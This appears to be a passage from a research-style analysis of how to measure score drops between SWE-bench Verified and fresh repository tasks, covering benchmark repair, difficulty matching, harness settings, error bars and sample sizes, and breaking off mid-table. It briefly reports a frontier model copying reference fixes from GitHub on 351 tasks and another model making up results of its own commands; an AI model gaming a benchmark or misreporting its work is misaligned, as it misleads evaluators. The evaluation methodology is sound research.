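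*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, October 2026) is a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the review. They added missing requirements to the instructions but did not change tests to suit wrong instructions. They accepted a reworded instruction only after a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch, solved the task from the new text. The team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642.

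| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded | Effect of the fault on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instruction does not state | 119 | 22 | Lowers them |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 | Lowers them |
| Instruction gives away the solution or tests | 18 | 4 | Raises them |
| Tests are too weak | 1 | 33 | Mostly raises them |
| Fault in the grading program or container | 228 | 19 | Mostly lowers them |
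| Other | 15 | 6 | Unclear |

The 480 tasks in the table are 66% of the benchmark. Most of the 228 grading repairs were meant to prevent crashes and timeouts by narrowing the set of tests the program ran, so the 66% does not measure how many old grades were wrong.

One of the reworded tasks asks the agent to list the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, agents reported "Sample.app", taken from its folder. The hidden test required "Sample", but the instruction did not include a rule about dropping the ending. No agent setup had solved this task, but all five systems did after the engineers added the rule. Dan and colleagues report that no earlier setup had solved 18 of a group of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, and that all the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18. Those 15 tasks were worth about two points of the original benchmark.

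The strongest system, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness, resolves 99.4% of the repaired tasks. If a system that strong were tested on a fresh set of similar difficulty, nearly all its failures would come from faulty tasks, so its drop would mostly measure the difference in fault rates between the two sets. The old set needs checking too, because removing faulty tasks only from the fresh set makes the drop look too small. Epoch AI reports on its SWE-bench Verified page that it uses only the 484 of the 500 tasks that it could validate on its own machines, and OpenAI found faults when it audited part of Verified.

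Dan and colleagues also found that one frontier model with internet access had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. No date rule prevents this copying, because the fix for a fresh task is also on GitHub by the time anyone can use the task. Internet access can therefore raise the score on fresh tasks and hide a drop.

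### Matching the two sets

The tester also has to make sound, fresh tasks comparable in difficulty to the old ones. Gold patch size is the easiest thing to match. The average gold patch in SWE-bench-Live changes 102.6 lines in 3.3 files, while Pan and colleagues counted 33 lines in 1.7 files for SWE-bench. The SWE-bench-Live median is only 24 lines, so a small number of very large patches account for much of the difference. A tester should match the whole distribution, since two sets with the same average can contain very different tasks.

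Zhang, He and colleagues found that their best agent resolved 48% of the tasks whose gold patch changed fewer than five lines in one file, but less than 10% of those that needed three or more files or over 100 lines. A hypothetical agent that resolves 48% of small tasks and 10% of large ones, whatever their age, would score 36.6% on an old set in which 70% of the tasks are small and 25.2% on a fresh set in which 40% are small. This drop of 11.4 points comes entirely from the mix of tasks. Weighting the fresh results so that small tasks count for 70% removes it.

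Patch size is an imperfect guide to difficulty. Badertdinov and colleagues point out that a change to many files may only repeat one simple edit, and that a vague issue can make even a single-file change hard. Taking the old and new tasks from the same repositories removes some of the remaining differences between them. SWE-bench-Live has 216 tasks from eight of the original SWE-bench repositories, which a tester could compare with Verified tasks from the same projects. Because both sets share repositories, this comparison cannot show whether familiarity with those repositories raises scores, so the tester still needs equally hard tasks from other repositories.

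The most direct way to compare difficulty is to have people attempt both sets. The screeners for Verified only estimated how long each task would take. If three engineers each attempted 100 tasks from each set, at up to an hour per task, they would need up to 600 hours, about 1.5 times what the engineers spent on SWE-Bench Pro V2.

### Earlier studies that matched carefully

Researchers have made such a comparison for school mathematics. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned a new problem set, GSM1k, to imitate GSM8k, a benchmark of arithmetic word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Writers saw three GSM8k problems that took a given number of steps to solve, then wrote new ones that took the same number, without help from a language model. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed the checks. The team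 then discarded 170 more so that the sizes of the answers also matched those in GSM8k, leaving 1,205.

The GSM1k paper tested in three ways whether its new problems matched those in GSM8k. Annotators shown four GSM8k problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 GSM1k problems in the same time, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier. Two models older than GSM8k scored about the same on both sets, but they were weak models, so this check could not have revealed much.

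This made it hard to blame a drop in scores on difficulty. The largest drops on the new problems were about 8 points, and nearly every version and size of Phi and Mistral scored lower. Frontier models showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's problems also tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had memorised some of those problems. But Phi-2, whose score dropped by 6 points, still solved over half of the new problems.

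Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, turned this kind of matching into a formal procedure. A holdout is a part of a dataset that its makers keep private for testing. Few benchmarks have one, so the researchers built a "retrospective holdout" for TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions. They accepted the new set only if it passed four tests:

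- Models from before TruthfulQA's release had to score about the same on both sets.
- A measure of similarity in meaning had to show no difference between the sets.
- A language model trained to sort old questions from new ones had to do no better than chance. It was right 53.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing.
- People had to be unable to pick the new question out of three. They managed it 31.3% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing.

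Some of the 20 models tested scored up to 16 points lower on the new questions. The drop was 11.1 points for GPT-4 and 13.1 for GPT-3.5. The new question set works only for models with a training cutoff before January 2024, when parts of it began to appear online.

The procedure can miss a real difference when the sample is small, because each test checks for clear evidence of one. For two of the three older models, the uncertainty on the difference in difficulty was between 7 and 8 points, so those two results alone could not have ruled out a gap of several points.

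Neither design transfers easily to repository tasks. A writer can aim for a three-step arithmetic problem, but someone collecting GitHub issues has to choose from what users reported. Models from before SWE-bench solve so few repository tasks that their scores are a poor measure of difficulty. Haimes and colleagues faced a similar problem, so they gave their older models example questions and accepted several answers. Allowing an old model many attempts at each coding task might help in the same way.

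Scale AI, the company behind GSM1k, later built SWE-Bench Pro to be harder than SWE-bench instead of matching it. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live control the age of their tasks, but they aren't designed to reproduce SWE-bench Verified's mix of projects and difficulty. A tester who uses either as the fresh set has to match the tasks on project and difficulty afterwards.

### Tasks selected to be hard

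Some new benchmarks cannot be matched to an older one. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, November 2026) presents 100 tasks that engineers wrote for codebases they knew well. The changes had never been public, and the team keeps 76 of the tasks private, so memorisation is unlikely. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 67.3%, far below what leading models score on SWE-Bench Pro V2.

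That score is low, but it isn't a drop, because the team chose the final tasks for being difficult for current frontier models. Suppose engineers write 300 tasks and a model solves 225 of them, or 75%. If the team keeps the 75 tasks the model failed and 25 that it solved, the model will score about 25% on the final set, even though it hasn't changed. It may score slightly higher on a second run, because some of the failures were bad luck.

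ExpertCrowd-SWE also has no older set to compare its results with. Its median solution changes 471 lines, and its grading gives partial credit. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 67.3%, but would score 26.6% if only complete solutions counted. The drop from the model's score on another benchmark could therefore look small or very large, depending on which of these figures is used.

Filtering tasks by difficulty can also distort comparisons between models, because it usually lowers the score of the model used as the filter more than the scores of others. Dobrovolskii and colleagues removed most of the tasks that a small model, Qwen 3.8 27B, had solved in all three attempts. Qwen resolved 42.7% of the final benchmark, but the filter had removed many of the tasks it solved most reliably, while it lowered other models' scores only by removing tasks that were also easy for them. Haimes and colleagues had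 the same problem with TruthfulQA, whose makers built part of the benchmark by discarding questions that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly. To match that part, Haimes and colleagues needed to filter their new questions with the same model, which was no longer available, so they left that part out of the comparison.

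## Running both sets and computing the drop

Even well-matched tasks give a misleading drop if the agent works under different conditions on the two sets, so the tester has to use the same model version, harness and settings for both.

### One setup for both sets

Changing the harness can move a score more than changing the tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open models on all 500 Verified tasks in two harnesses, ten times each. Devstral-2 resolved 63.5% of the tasks in a minimal harness called nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym. A tester who ran Verified in nano-agent and fresh tasks in R2E-Gym could find a drop of nearly 29 points even if the two sets were equally hard.

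Comparing two models doesn't remove this problem. The same harness switch raised the score of DeepSWE-preview, whose developers had trained it in R2E-Gym, from 31.4% to 34.4%. Devstral-2 therefore led by 32 points in one harness and by half a point in the other.

Updating the harness can also change the score. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's command-line harness, with the same model. Each release attempted the same 50 Verified tasks twice. The resolved rate averaged 30.5% and ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant trend over time.

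These swings come partly from the harness and partly from chance. Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute them to the harness because the two runs agreed on 87.7% of the task attempts. But disagreement on the other 12.3% implies a chance error of about 2.5 points in each release's score, and errors of that size would spread 35 scores over about 10 points, compared with the observed range of 16. The harness also matters, because the share of tasks on which the agent produced any patch ranged from 52% to 94%, which is far too wide for chance. Qwen Code had about ten releases a week, so a tester who lets it update itself may run the two sets on different versions.

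An identical harness can still suit some models better than others. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) built one harness with small adjustments for each model family. Telling Claude models to make 50 or more tool calls helped them, but Gemini and Grok models given the same prompt often made empty calls until they reached that number. With the adjustments, the harness matched or beat 61 of 66 published scores. A tester can use the same harness for every model or adjust it for each, as long as each model runs with the same version on both sets. A poorly fitting harness is still a risk because it lowers the benchmark score, which leaves less room for a drop.

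Several other settings need the same care:

- **Steps, context and time.** Limits hurt the models that work in many small steps. In February 2026, according to the SWE-rebench (2026) leaderboard, Qwen3-Coder-Next took about 154 turns per task, nearly twice the leaderboard's earlier limit of 80 steps. Raising a limit may not help much, though. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort went from 36.3% to 38.3% when the team doubled its limit to 160 steps. If fresh tasks need more steps than old ones, the same limit will cost more points on the fresh set, so the tester should count how often the agent reaches it on each.
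- **Reasoning effort and temperature.** The open model gpt-oss-120b nearly doubled its resolved rate in high-effort mode. Temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, can matter as much. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview resolved 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.
- **Access to the answers.** The tester should block web search on both sets and remove any project history from after the issue. Gupta and colleagues found later history in the public containers of SWE-Bench Pro, which raised some models' scores by up to 6.9%. If only the old containers have this flaw, the agent can copy fixes on the old set alone, and the result looks like a drop.
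- **Number of runs.** Both scores should be averages over the same number of runs. Taking the best run on one set and the average on the other creates a drop out of chance.

### Why a developer's own score is a poor baseline

The gap between a developer's published Verified score and an independent score on fresh tasks can partly reflect different test settings, because developers choose settings that show their models at their best. Anthropic's 81.42% for Claude Opus 4.6 is an average over 25 runs with a modified prompt, according to Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* (2026). SWE-rebench gives every model the same prompts, the same simple harness and at most 128,000 tokens of context, and averages five runs.

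The size of the drop depends on the fresh tasks and the harness. Opus 4.6 scored 51.7% on the leaderboard's January 2026 tasks and 65.3% on the February ones, for drops of 29.7 and 16.1 points. In Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, the model scored 58.4% on the same February tasks, a drop of 23.0 points. SWE-rebench explains that this score is lower partly because products like Claude Code may ask a question or wait for confirmation, which ends an automated run without a patch.

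Independent testers can't always reproduce a published score, even on the same benchmark. In *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, Cognition tried to match OpenAI's result for GPT-5.3-Codex on SWE-Bench Pro in three harnesses, but its best attempt, 54.0%, fell slightly short. For Claude Opus 4.6, Cognition published the best result from three harnesses, which favours high scores. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5.4 models did better in OpenAI's Codex harness than in one that offered only a terminal.

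Developers have also left out tasks that wouldn't run on their machines. According to Epoch AI's SWE-bench Verified page, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. These omissions probably matter less than the harness. Leaving out the 16 tasks Epoch excludes would change GPT-5 Mini's score by only 0.1 points, but scores rose significantly when Epoch upgraded its harness, containers and token limits in February 2026. Epoch re-ran the key models instead of mixing old and new results.

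The best baseline is a Verified run in the same harness as the fresh tasks. The benchmark's own leaderboard is a partial substitute. Willison (2026) points out in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* that the benchmark's team ran the current models itself that month, so model developers did not choose the settings. Those scores are comparable with one another, but they come from the mini-SWE-agent harness, so subtracting a SWE-rebench score from one of them still mixes two setups.

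### A leaderboard that changed its method

Between its January and February 2026 updates, SWE-rebench changed both its tasks and how it ran them. It replaced 48 tasks with 57 new ones from 46 repositories. It also removed the 80-step limit and took the worked demonstrations out of the prompt, since newer models no longer needed them. For some tasks, it added the names and descriptions of functions that the hidden tests call, so that a valid solution would not fail for using a different name.

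The table shows resolved rates in percent. The January figures for models other than Kimi come from AI-RADAR (2026), a news site.

| Model | Harness | January | February | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Standard | 37.9 | 58.5 | +20.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Standard | 43.8 | 57.4 | +13.6 |
| GLM-5 | Standard | 42.1 | 62.8 | +20.7 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Standard | 39.6 | 54.6 | +15.0 |
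| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Standard | 40.0 | 54.4 | +14.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 51.7 | 65.3 | +13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 52.9 | 58.4 | +5.5 |

Although the models had not changed, Kimi K2 Thinking led Kimi K2.5 by 5.9 points in January and trailed it by 1.1 in February. If these scores are subtracted from fixed Verified scores, K2.5's drop shrinks by more than 20 points in a month, and the Kimi model that appears to keep more of its benchmark performance changes.

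The last two rows roughly indicate the cause. Claude Code has its own prompts and limits, so removing the demonstrations and the step limit from the standard harness should not have affected its score. The new tasks and the added function names could have affected the scores in both setups. If nothing else changed in Claude Code, about 5.5 points of Opus 4.6's rise came from the tasks and the added names, and the other 8 came from the changes to the standard harness. This estimate is rough because it uses only about 50 tasks a month and the Claude Code setup may also have changed. Rerunning the January tasks under the February method would have separated the two effects properly.

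*GLM-5* (2026), the developers' report on the model of that name, cites its official SWE-rebench result as a sign that the model generalises to new problems. But without a Verified score from the same setup, a fresh score, whether 42.1% or 62.8%, does not show how much of the model's Verified performance carried over.

### Four measures of the drop

Let *V* be a model's resolved rate on Verified and *F* its resolved rate on the fresh tasks, both as fractions. For two models, A and B:

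*drop = V − F*

*relative drop = (V − F) / V*

*drop in log-odds = ln(V / (1 − V)) − ln(F / (1 − F))*

*difference in drops = (V_A − F_A) − (V_B − F_B)*

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model that resolves 75% of the original tasks has odds of 3 to 1. If it resolves 60% of the fresh tasks, its odds are 1.5 to 1. The drop is 15 percentage points, the relative drop is 20%, and the drop in log-odds is ln 3 − ln 1.5, or 0.69.

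These measures can disagree about which model lost more. The next table shows three invented models, none of which trained on the benchmark. In the first three rows, the fresh tasks are harder, which halves every model's odds of success. In the last three, the fresh tasks are as easy as the old ones, except that one in ten is impossible.

| Fresh tasks | V | F | Drop in points | Relative drop | Drop in log-odds |
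|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds halved | 97% | 94.2% | 2.8 | 3% | 0.69 |
| Odds halved | 75% | 60.0% | 15.0 | 20% | 0.69 |
| Odds halved | 10% | 5.3% | 4.7 | 47% | 0.69 |
| One in ten impossible | 97% | 87.3% | 9.7 | 10% | 1.55 |
| One in ten impossible | 75% | 67.5% | 7.5 | 10% | 0.37 |
| One in ten impossible | 10% | 9.0% | 1.0 | 10% | 0.12 |

When drops are measured in percentage points, a model near the floor can't fall far, and a model near the ceiling may barely fall when tasks get harder. The difference between two models' drops has the same weakness. If both models' odds of success halve, a model that scored 75% drops 12.2 points more than one that scored 97%, and a careless reader might conclude that the 75% model's developer had targeted the benchmark.

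The relative drop treats models equally when a fixed share of the fresh tasks is impossible, but it exaggerates small losses by weak models. A model that goes from 4% to 2% has lost half its score, but only 10 tasks in 500. Log-odds work well when the fresh tasks are harder overall, but they exaggerate the drops of strong models when some tasks are faulty. They are also unstable near the ends of the scale. On a set of 57 tasks, solving 56 instead of 55 raises the log-odds by 0.71, more than doubling the odds, and solving all 57 makes them infinite.

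The ceiling is a practical problem for current models. On 1 September 2026, the top three scores on Vals AI's SWE-bench Verified leaderboard were 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%. Targeting can add at most five points to the score of a model that would have reached 95% without it.

It is therefore best to publish both *V* and *F*, so that readers can compute any of the measures, and to compare models with similar Verified scores. Golubev and colleagues' trained agent and DeepSeek-V3-0324 suit this comparison because their Verified scores are less than a point apart. On the June tasks, the difference in their drops was −0.8 points. Their relative drops (19% and 20%) and drops in log-odds (0.32 and 0.35) are also close, so the choice of measure hardly matters for this pair.

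### Error from the runs and error from the tasks

SWE-rebench lists Claude Opus 4.6's February score as 65.3% ± 0.66. The 0.66 is a standard error, the typical size of a chance error, and it reflects only the differences between the leaderboard's five runs. Those differences were small because the model solved 34 of the 57 tasks in every run and 17 in none, so only the other 6 tasks could change the score between runs.

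Another month's issues might have contained more of the tasks that Opus 4.6 always solves, or fewer. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, accounts for this by treating the tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool. If a model attempts each of *n* tasks once and solves a share *p*, the standard error is:

*SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)*

With *p* = 0.653 and *n* = 57, the standard error is 6.3 points. Averaging five runs removes some of the run-to-run error included in the formula, but leaves about 6 points, nine times the published figure. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 53% to 77%. This interval may still be too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that such formulas understate the uncertainty with fewer than a few hundred tasks.

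GLM-4.7 shows the same contrast. The leaderboard lists ±0.74 for its February score. In the SWE-rebench V2 paper, Badertdinov and colleagues report a standard error for the model's score of 5.5 points on 60 Python tasks and 2.0 points on 300 tasks in five languages.

More runs reduce only the run-to-run error. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the lowest and highest scores from repeated runs of one agent on Verified differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, with a median standard deviation of 1.5 points. Setting the temperature to zero did not make the runs identical. Averaging five runs gives a run-to-run error of about 0.7 points (1.5 divided by √5), and averaging a hundred would reduce it to 0.15. But even after a hundred runs of Opus 4.6 on those 57 tasks, the error from the choice of tasks would still be about 6 points.

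Whether the second kind of error matters depends on the question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving test with published questions. If a candidate only has to know those questions, it doesn't matter which others the examiners might have chosen. Fresh tasks stand for new work in general, so their sampling error always counts toward the error in the drop. Verified's sampling error also counts if its 500 tasks stand for older issues in general, but if the suspicion is about those tasks specifically, only their run-to-run error counts.

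Tasks from one repository also tend to succeed or fail together, so a set of them is less informative than the same number of independent tasks. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error, which adds the correlations between tasks in the same group. On one reading test with many questions per passage, it was three times the ordinary standard error. February's 57 fresh tasks came from 46 repositories, so the correction would be small. But nearly half of Verified comes from Django. If results within a repository had a correlation of just 0.01, the clustered standard error on Verified would be about 1.5 times the ordinary one. Verified has only 12 repositories, so the size of the correction is hard to estimate.

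### What comparing models on the same tasks gains

The two sets contain different tasks, so their errors add up in a single model's drop:

*SE of the drop = √(SE_old² + SE_fresh²)*

When two models attempt the same tasks, some of the error cancels, because an unusually hard batch lowers both scores. The error of the gap between them depends on the correlation *r* between their results, task by task:

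*SE of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)*

If each model's score has an error of 6 points, the gap between two models has an error of 8.5 points when they attempt separate sets of tasks. When they attempt the same tasks, the error falls to 6.0 points if their scores have a correlation of 0.5, and to 3.8 points if the correlation is 0.8. The difference between the two models' drops is their gap on the old tasks minus their gap on the fresh ones, so using the same tasks for both models reduces the error in both gaps. The error of this difference is the square root of the sum of the two gaps' squared errors.

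Repeated runs help more here than for a single score. Pairing removes much of the error from the choice of tasks, and most of the remaining error is often run-to-run error, which averaging reduces. Wang calculates the smallest significant difference between two models that score near 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 short coding problems. It is 11 points with separate problem sets and one run each, 8 points with the same problems and one run each, and 2 to 4 points with the same problems and many runs.

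Pairing needs results for each task, but totals from repeated runs are enough to estimate the run-to-run error of a gap between two models. In February, that error was 0.66 points for Kimi K2.5 and 2.76 for Kimi K2 Thinking, so K2.5's lead of 1.1 points had an error of 2.8. Another five runs on the same 57 tasks could easily have put K2 Thinking ahead again.

### How many fresh tasks to collect

Suppose a model resolves 70% of 500 old tasks, and the tester wants to detect a fall to 60% on fresh ones. The usual standard is a test at the 5% level with 80% power. Such a test gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no real drop, and detects a real drop of 10 points 80% of the time.

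The real drop then has to be 2.8 times its standard error. Of this, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. A drop of 10 points therefore allows a standard error of 3.57 points, or 0.0357, whose square is 0.00127. The old tasks use up 0.7 × 0.3 / 500 = 0.00042 of that, which leaves 0.00085 for the fresh ones:

*n = (0.6 × 0.4) / 0.00085 ≈ 280*

With February's 57 tasks, the smallest drop the tester could reliably detect would be about 19 points.

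A fall from 70% to 65% is much harder to detect. The squared error can be at most 0.00032, but the old tasks alone contribute 0.00042, so no number of fresh tasks would be enough. The tester can instead treat Verified as a fixed set and run it several times. With five runs and a typical run-to-run error, detecting a 5-point drop takes about 830 fresh tasks, and a 10-point drop takes about 195. The result then only compares the model's performance on those 500 tasks with its performance on new work.

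To compare two models' drops, a tester can use Wang's rule of thumb that, with one run per task, the error of the gap between two models is usually about as large as the error of one model's score. Detecting a 10-point difference in drops between two models that score near 70% therefore also takes roughly 280 fresh tasks, or fewer if the tester averages several runs.

Reaching 280 tasks takes about six months at SWE-rebench's recent pace. It had 215 tasks from 2026, including the batch of 110 for March, April and part of May reported in AI-RADAR's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* (2026). A tester can also pool older months, since Andriushchenko's *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (2026) lists 860 Python tasks in monthly sets with containers ready to run. But the pooled months must all follow the model's release. The published scores from before and after the February change can't be combined, so the tester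 has to rerun every month's tasks in one setup.

These figures are for one planned comparison. If 40 models have no real drop, testing each at the 5% level will produce two false alarms on average, and because the models share the same tasks, one unlucky batch of tasks can produce many at once. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing model scores, can correct for the number of comparisons and calculate how many tasks are needed to detect a given gap.

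## How large the drops have been on repository tasks

Few published comparisons run the same agent in the same setup on both Verified and fresh tasks. The two best-known date from 2025, and newer models score much higher. The best agent in either study resolved 43.2% of Verified, while *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of programming with AI, lists Claude Fable 5 at 95.0%. The older figures still help show what a drop consists of, but they do not describe current agents.

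### Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-bench-Live

Zhang, He and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the OpenHands harness resolved 43.20% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified and 19.25% of the 1,319 tasks on SWE-bench-Live, with the same limit of 60 steps. They had first tried 12 combinations of harness and model on a 300-task sample of SWE-bench-Live, where scores ranged from 7.0% to 17.7%, and then run the best three on the full set, where this combination scored highest. They ran it on Verified themselves because the leading entries on that leaderboard, which were above 60% at the time, often used far more attempts or steps per task.

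The drop is 24.0 points, or 1.16 in log-odds. Its standard error is about 2.5 points if we treat both sets as samples, so chance cannot explain it.

Rerunning Verified greatly changed the measured drop. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 52.8% on Verified in mini-SWE-agent and 63.7% in the developer's harness. Without the rerun, subtracting 19.25% from the developer's figure would have given a drop of 44 points, nearly half of it due to the change of setup.

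The team reran only this one combination, so Claude's drop can't be compared with another model's. If a fault in the fresh tasks would have lowered every model's score, its full effect is included in Claude's drop. The step limit may also have lowered the score more on the fresh set, where 14% of attempts produced no patch that could be applied to the code.

### Most of the fall happened in familiar repositories

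Claude resolved 22.96% of the 216 SWE-bench-Live tasks from original SWE-bench repositories and 18.89% of the 1,103 from other projects. (Together these rates imply 19.6% overall, slightly more than the published 19.25%, so one of the figures must be a little off.)

Scores fell 20.2 points from SWE-bench Verified to new issues in familiar repositories, and adding unfamiliar repositories lowered them another 3.7 points. About 85% of the drop therefore occurred within familiar repositories, so familiarity with SWE-bench's repositories cannot explain that part unless it fades quickly as the code changes.

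Zhang and colleagues take the 4.1-point gap between the two groups as evidence that agents are overfitted to SWE-bench. But the gap has a standard error of 3.1 points, which gives a 95% interval from about −2 to +10, so the true gap could easily be zero.

It could also be an underestimate. The familiar repositories average 744 files, compared with 383 for the others, and the agent generally did worse in large projects. It often resolved more than 20% of the tasks in repositories with under 100 files and 20,000 lines of code, but rarely more than 5% in those with over 500 files. Based on size alone, the agent should have scored lower in the familiar repositories, but it scored higher. Knowledge of the code might explain this, but so might clearer issues or better documentation in these well-established projects.

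The 20-point fall in familiar repositories could mean that Claude remembered some of Verified's tasks, or that the new tasks were harder or more often faulty. GPT-4o's results give a rough idea of how much faults and difficulty could matter. Its score rose from 16% to 33.2% after OpenAI screened the tasks, a 2.6-fold increase in the odds of success. Nobody screened SWE-bench-Live by hand. Dividing Claude's odds on Verified by 2.6 gives an expected score of 22.6% on unscreened tasks, close to its actual 22.96% on new issues from familiar repositories.

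The close match is partly luck. The 2.6 figure comes from another model, and SWE-bench-Live has stricter tests than the original SWE-bench and may have more or fewer faulty tasks. Still, the calculation shows that a drop this large can occur without memorisation or targeting.

### Issue dates and patch sizes

Claude's resolved rate on SWE-bench-Live stayed roughly level from the first quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, dipping slightly at the end of 2024 and then recovering. It shows neither the steady decline that changing software would cause nor the single fall at the training cutoff that memorisation would cause.

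Each quarter has around 250 tasks, which gives its score an error of about 2.5 points, so a decline of a few points could go unnoticed. The flat trend is also weak evidence about Verified itself, because a model could have memorized Verified's fixes without memorizing any from 2024. Half of Verified's issues date from 2020 or earlier, and they had been part of a famous benchmark for more than a year when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out.

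Patch size had a much larger effect than date, and the agent resolved none of the tasks that needed changes to seven or more files. But Claude's 43.2% on Verified is close to its 48% on the smallest fresh tasks, so patch size could explain the whole drop only if the great majority of Verified's fixes were that small. Zhang and colleagues did not reweight the fresh tasks to match Verified by patch size, which would have shown how much of the 24-point drop remained.

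### Seven open models on SWE-rebench

Badertdinov and colleagues ran seven open models on SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-rebench tasks from March and April 2025. They used their leaderboard's usual harness and ran each model five times. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 105 fresh tasks.

The table gives resolved rates in percent and the drop on two scales. The last column shows the score each model would have on the fresh tasks if those tasks cut every model's odds of success by 40%, roughly the average cut.

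| Model | Verified | March–April 2025 | Drop in points | Drop in log-odds | Expected if odds fall by 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.7 | 21.3 | 18.4 | 0.89 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3-1226 | 35.2 | 21.9 | 13.3 | 0.66 | 24.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.1 | 11.2 | 6.9 | 0.56 | 11.7 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 16.0 | 12.2 | 3.8 | 0.32 | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3 | 9.3 | 2.0 | 0.22 | 7.1 |
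| Llama-4-Scout | 8.8 | 5.3 | 3.5 | 0.54 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 4.9 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 0.44 | 3.0 |

DeepSeek-V3-0324's score fell by nine times as many points as Qwen2.5-72B's, but by four times as much in log-odds (0.89 against 0.22). Much of the contrast in points arises because Qwen's score could fall by at most 11.3 points.

Cutting every model's odds of solving a task by 40% predicts six of the seven fresh scores to within 3 points. Harder or faultier tasks are enough to explain those six. DeepSeek-V3-0324 scored 7 points below the prediction, but the sampling of 105 tasks alone gives its fresh score an error of up to 4 points. Its odds fell by a factor of 2.4, slightly less than the factor of 2.6 between GPT-4o's odds on screened and unscreened tasks.

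DeepSeek-V3-0324 is an update of DeepSeek-V3-1226, so the two can be compared directly. The update gained 4.5 points on Verified and lost 0.6 on the March–April tasks, which would fit extra training that mainly helped with the benchmark. On SWE-rebench's January tasks, however, the update scored 2.6 points higher than the earlier version. Run-to-run error on either of these fresh comparisons is about 1.7 points, not counting error from the choice of tasks. Golubev and colleagues also found much smaller drops for the same update on tasks from May and June, so the result depends on the batch too.

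Some of the low scores reflect trouble using the harness more than poor programming. Qwen2.5-Coder often made up the results of its own commands or kept repeating badly formatted ones. A model that fails this way will score near zero on any set of tasks, so its drop will look small.

Weaker models have more room to fall when a task counts as solved if any of the five runs succeeded. By that measure, Qwen2.5-72B drops 8.8 points, from 27.8% to 19.0%, compared with 2.0 points in its average score. DeepSeek-V3-0324 drops from 57.4% to 32.4%. In log-odds, the drops are 0.50 and 1.03, so DeepSeek's is about twice as large as Qwen's, rather than four times as large, as it was with average scores.

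Badertdinov and colleagues chose models from 2024 and early 2025 because these were the most likely to have been trained on Verified's tasks. As a result, the table has no model from before SWE-bench to serve as a control. They conclude only that contamination might have inflated some models' scores.

The same study also compared two batches of fresh tasks from one pipeline, which removes most of the differences in how the earlier and later tasks were built. It ran 13 model configurations on 117 tasks from January and the 105 from March and April (task counts are again inferred from the percentages). Twelve of the 13 scores changed by less than 4 points, and nine went up. GPT-4.1 fell from 31.1% to 26.7%, which Badertdinov and colleagues single out as a noticeable decline, but the choice of tasks alone could give that 4.4-point difference an error of about 6 points.

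Many of the 13 models were released after January, so they could have trained on the January fixes, but they show no sign of an advantage on them. This is only weak evidence against memorisation, because training data usually ends months before a release and many of these models may have been trained on neither batch.

### A 2026 model and disguised repositories

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later reported an even larger drop. GPT-5.4-mini, run in the mini-SWE-agent harness, resolved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified and 17.3% of 110 SWE-rebench tasks from March 2026, all created after the model's release. The drop was 29.5 points, with a standard error of about 4. The odds of success fell by a factor of 4.2, compared with 3.2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on all of SWE-bench-Live.

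The researchers also ran both sets with the repositories disguised. A language model reworded the issues, and a program renamed the project's files, classes and functions. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. The program translated the agent's commands back into the original names before running them, so the agent worked on the same bug with the same tests. The researchers also reordered definitions within the relevant files and rewrote some code near the bug without changing what it did. They gave each task three disguises and averaged the results.

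| Repositories shown to GPT-5.4-mini | Verified | Fresh tasks | Drop in points |
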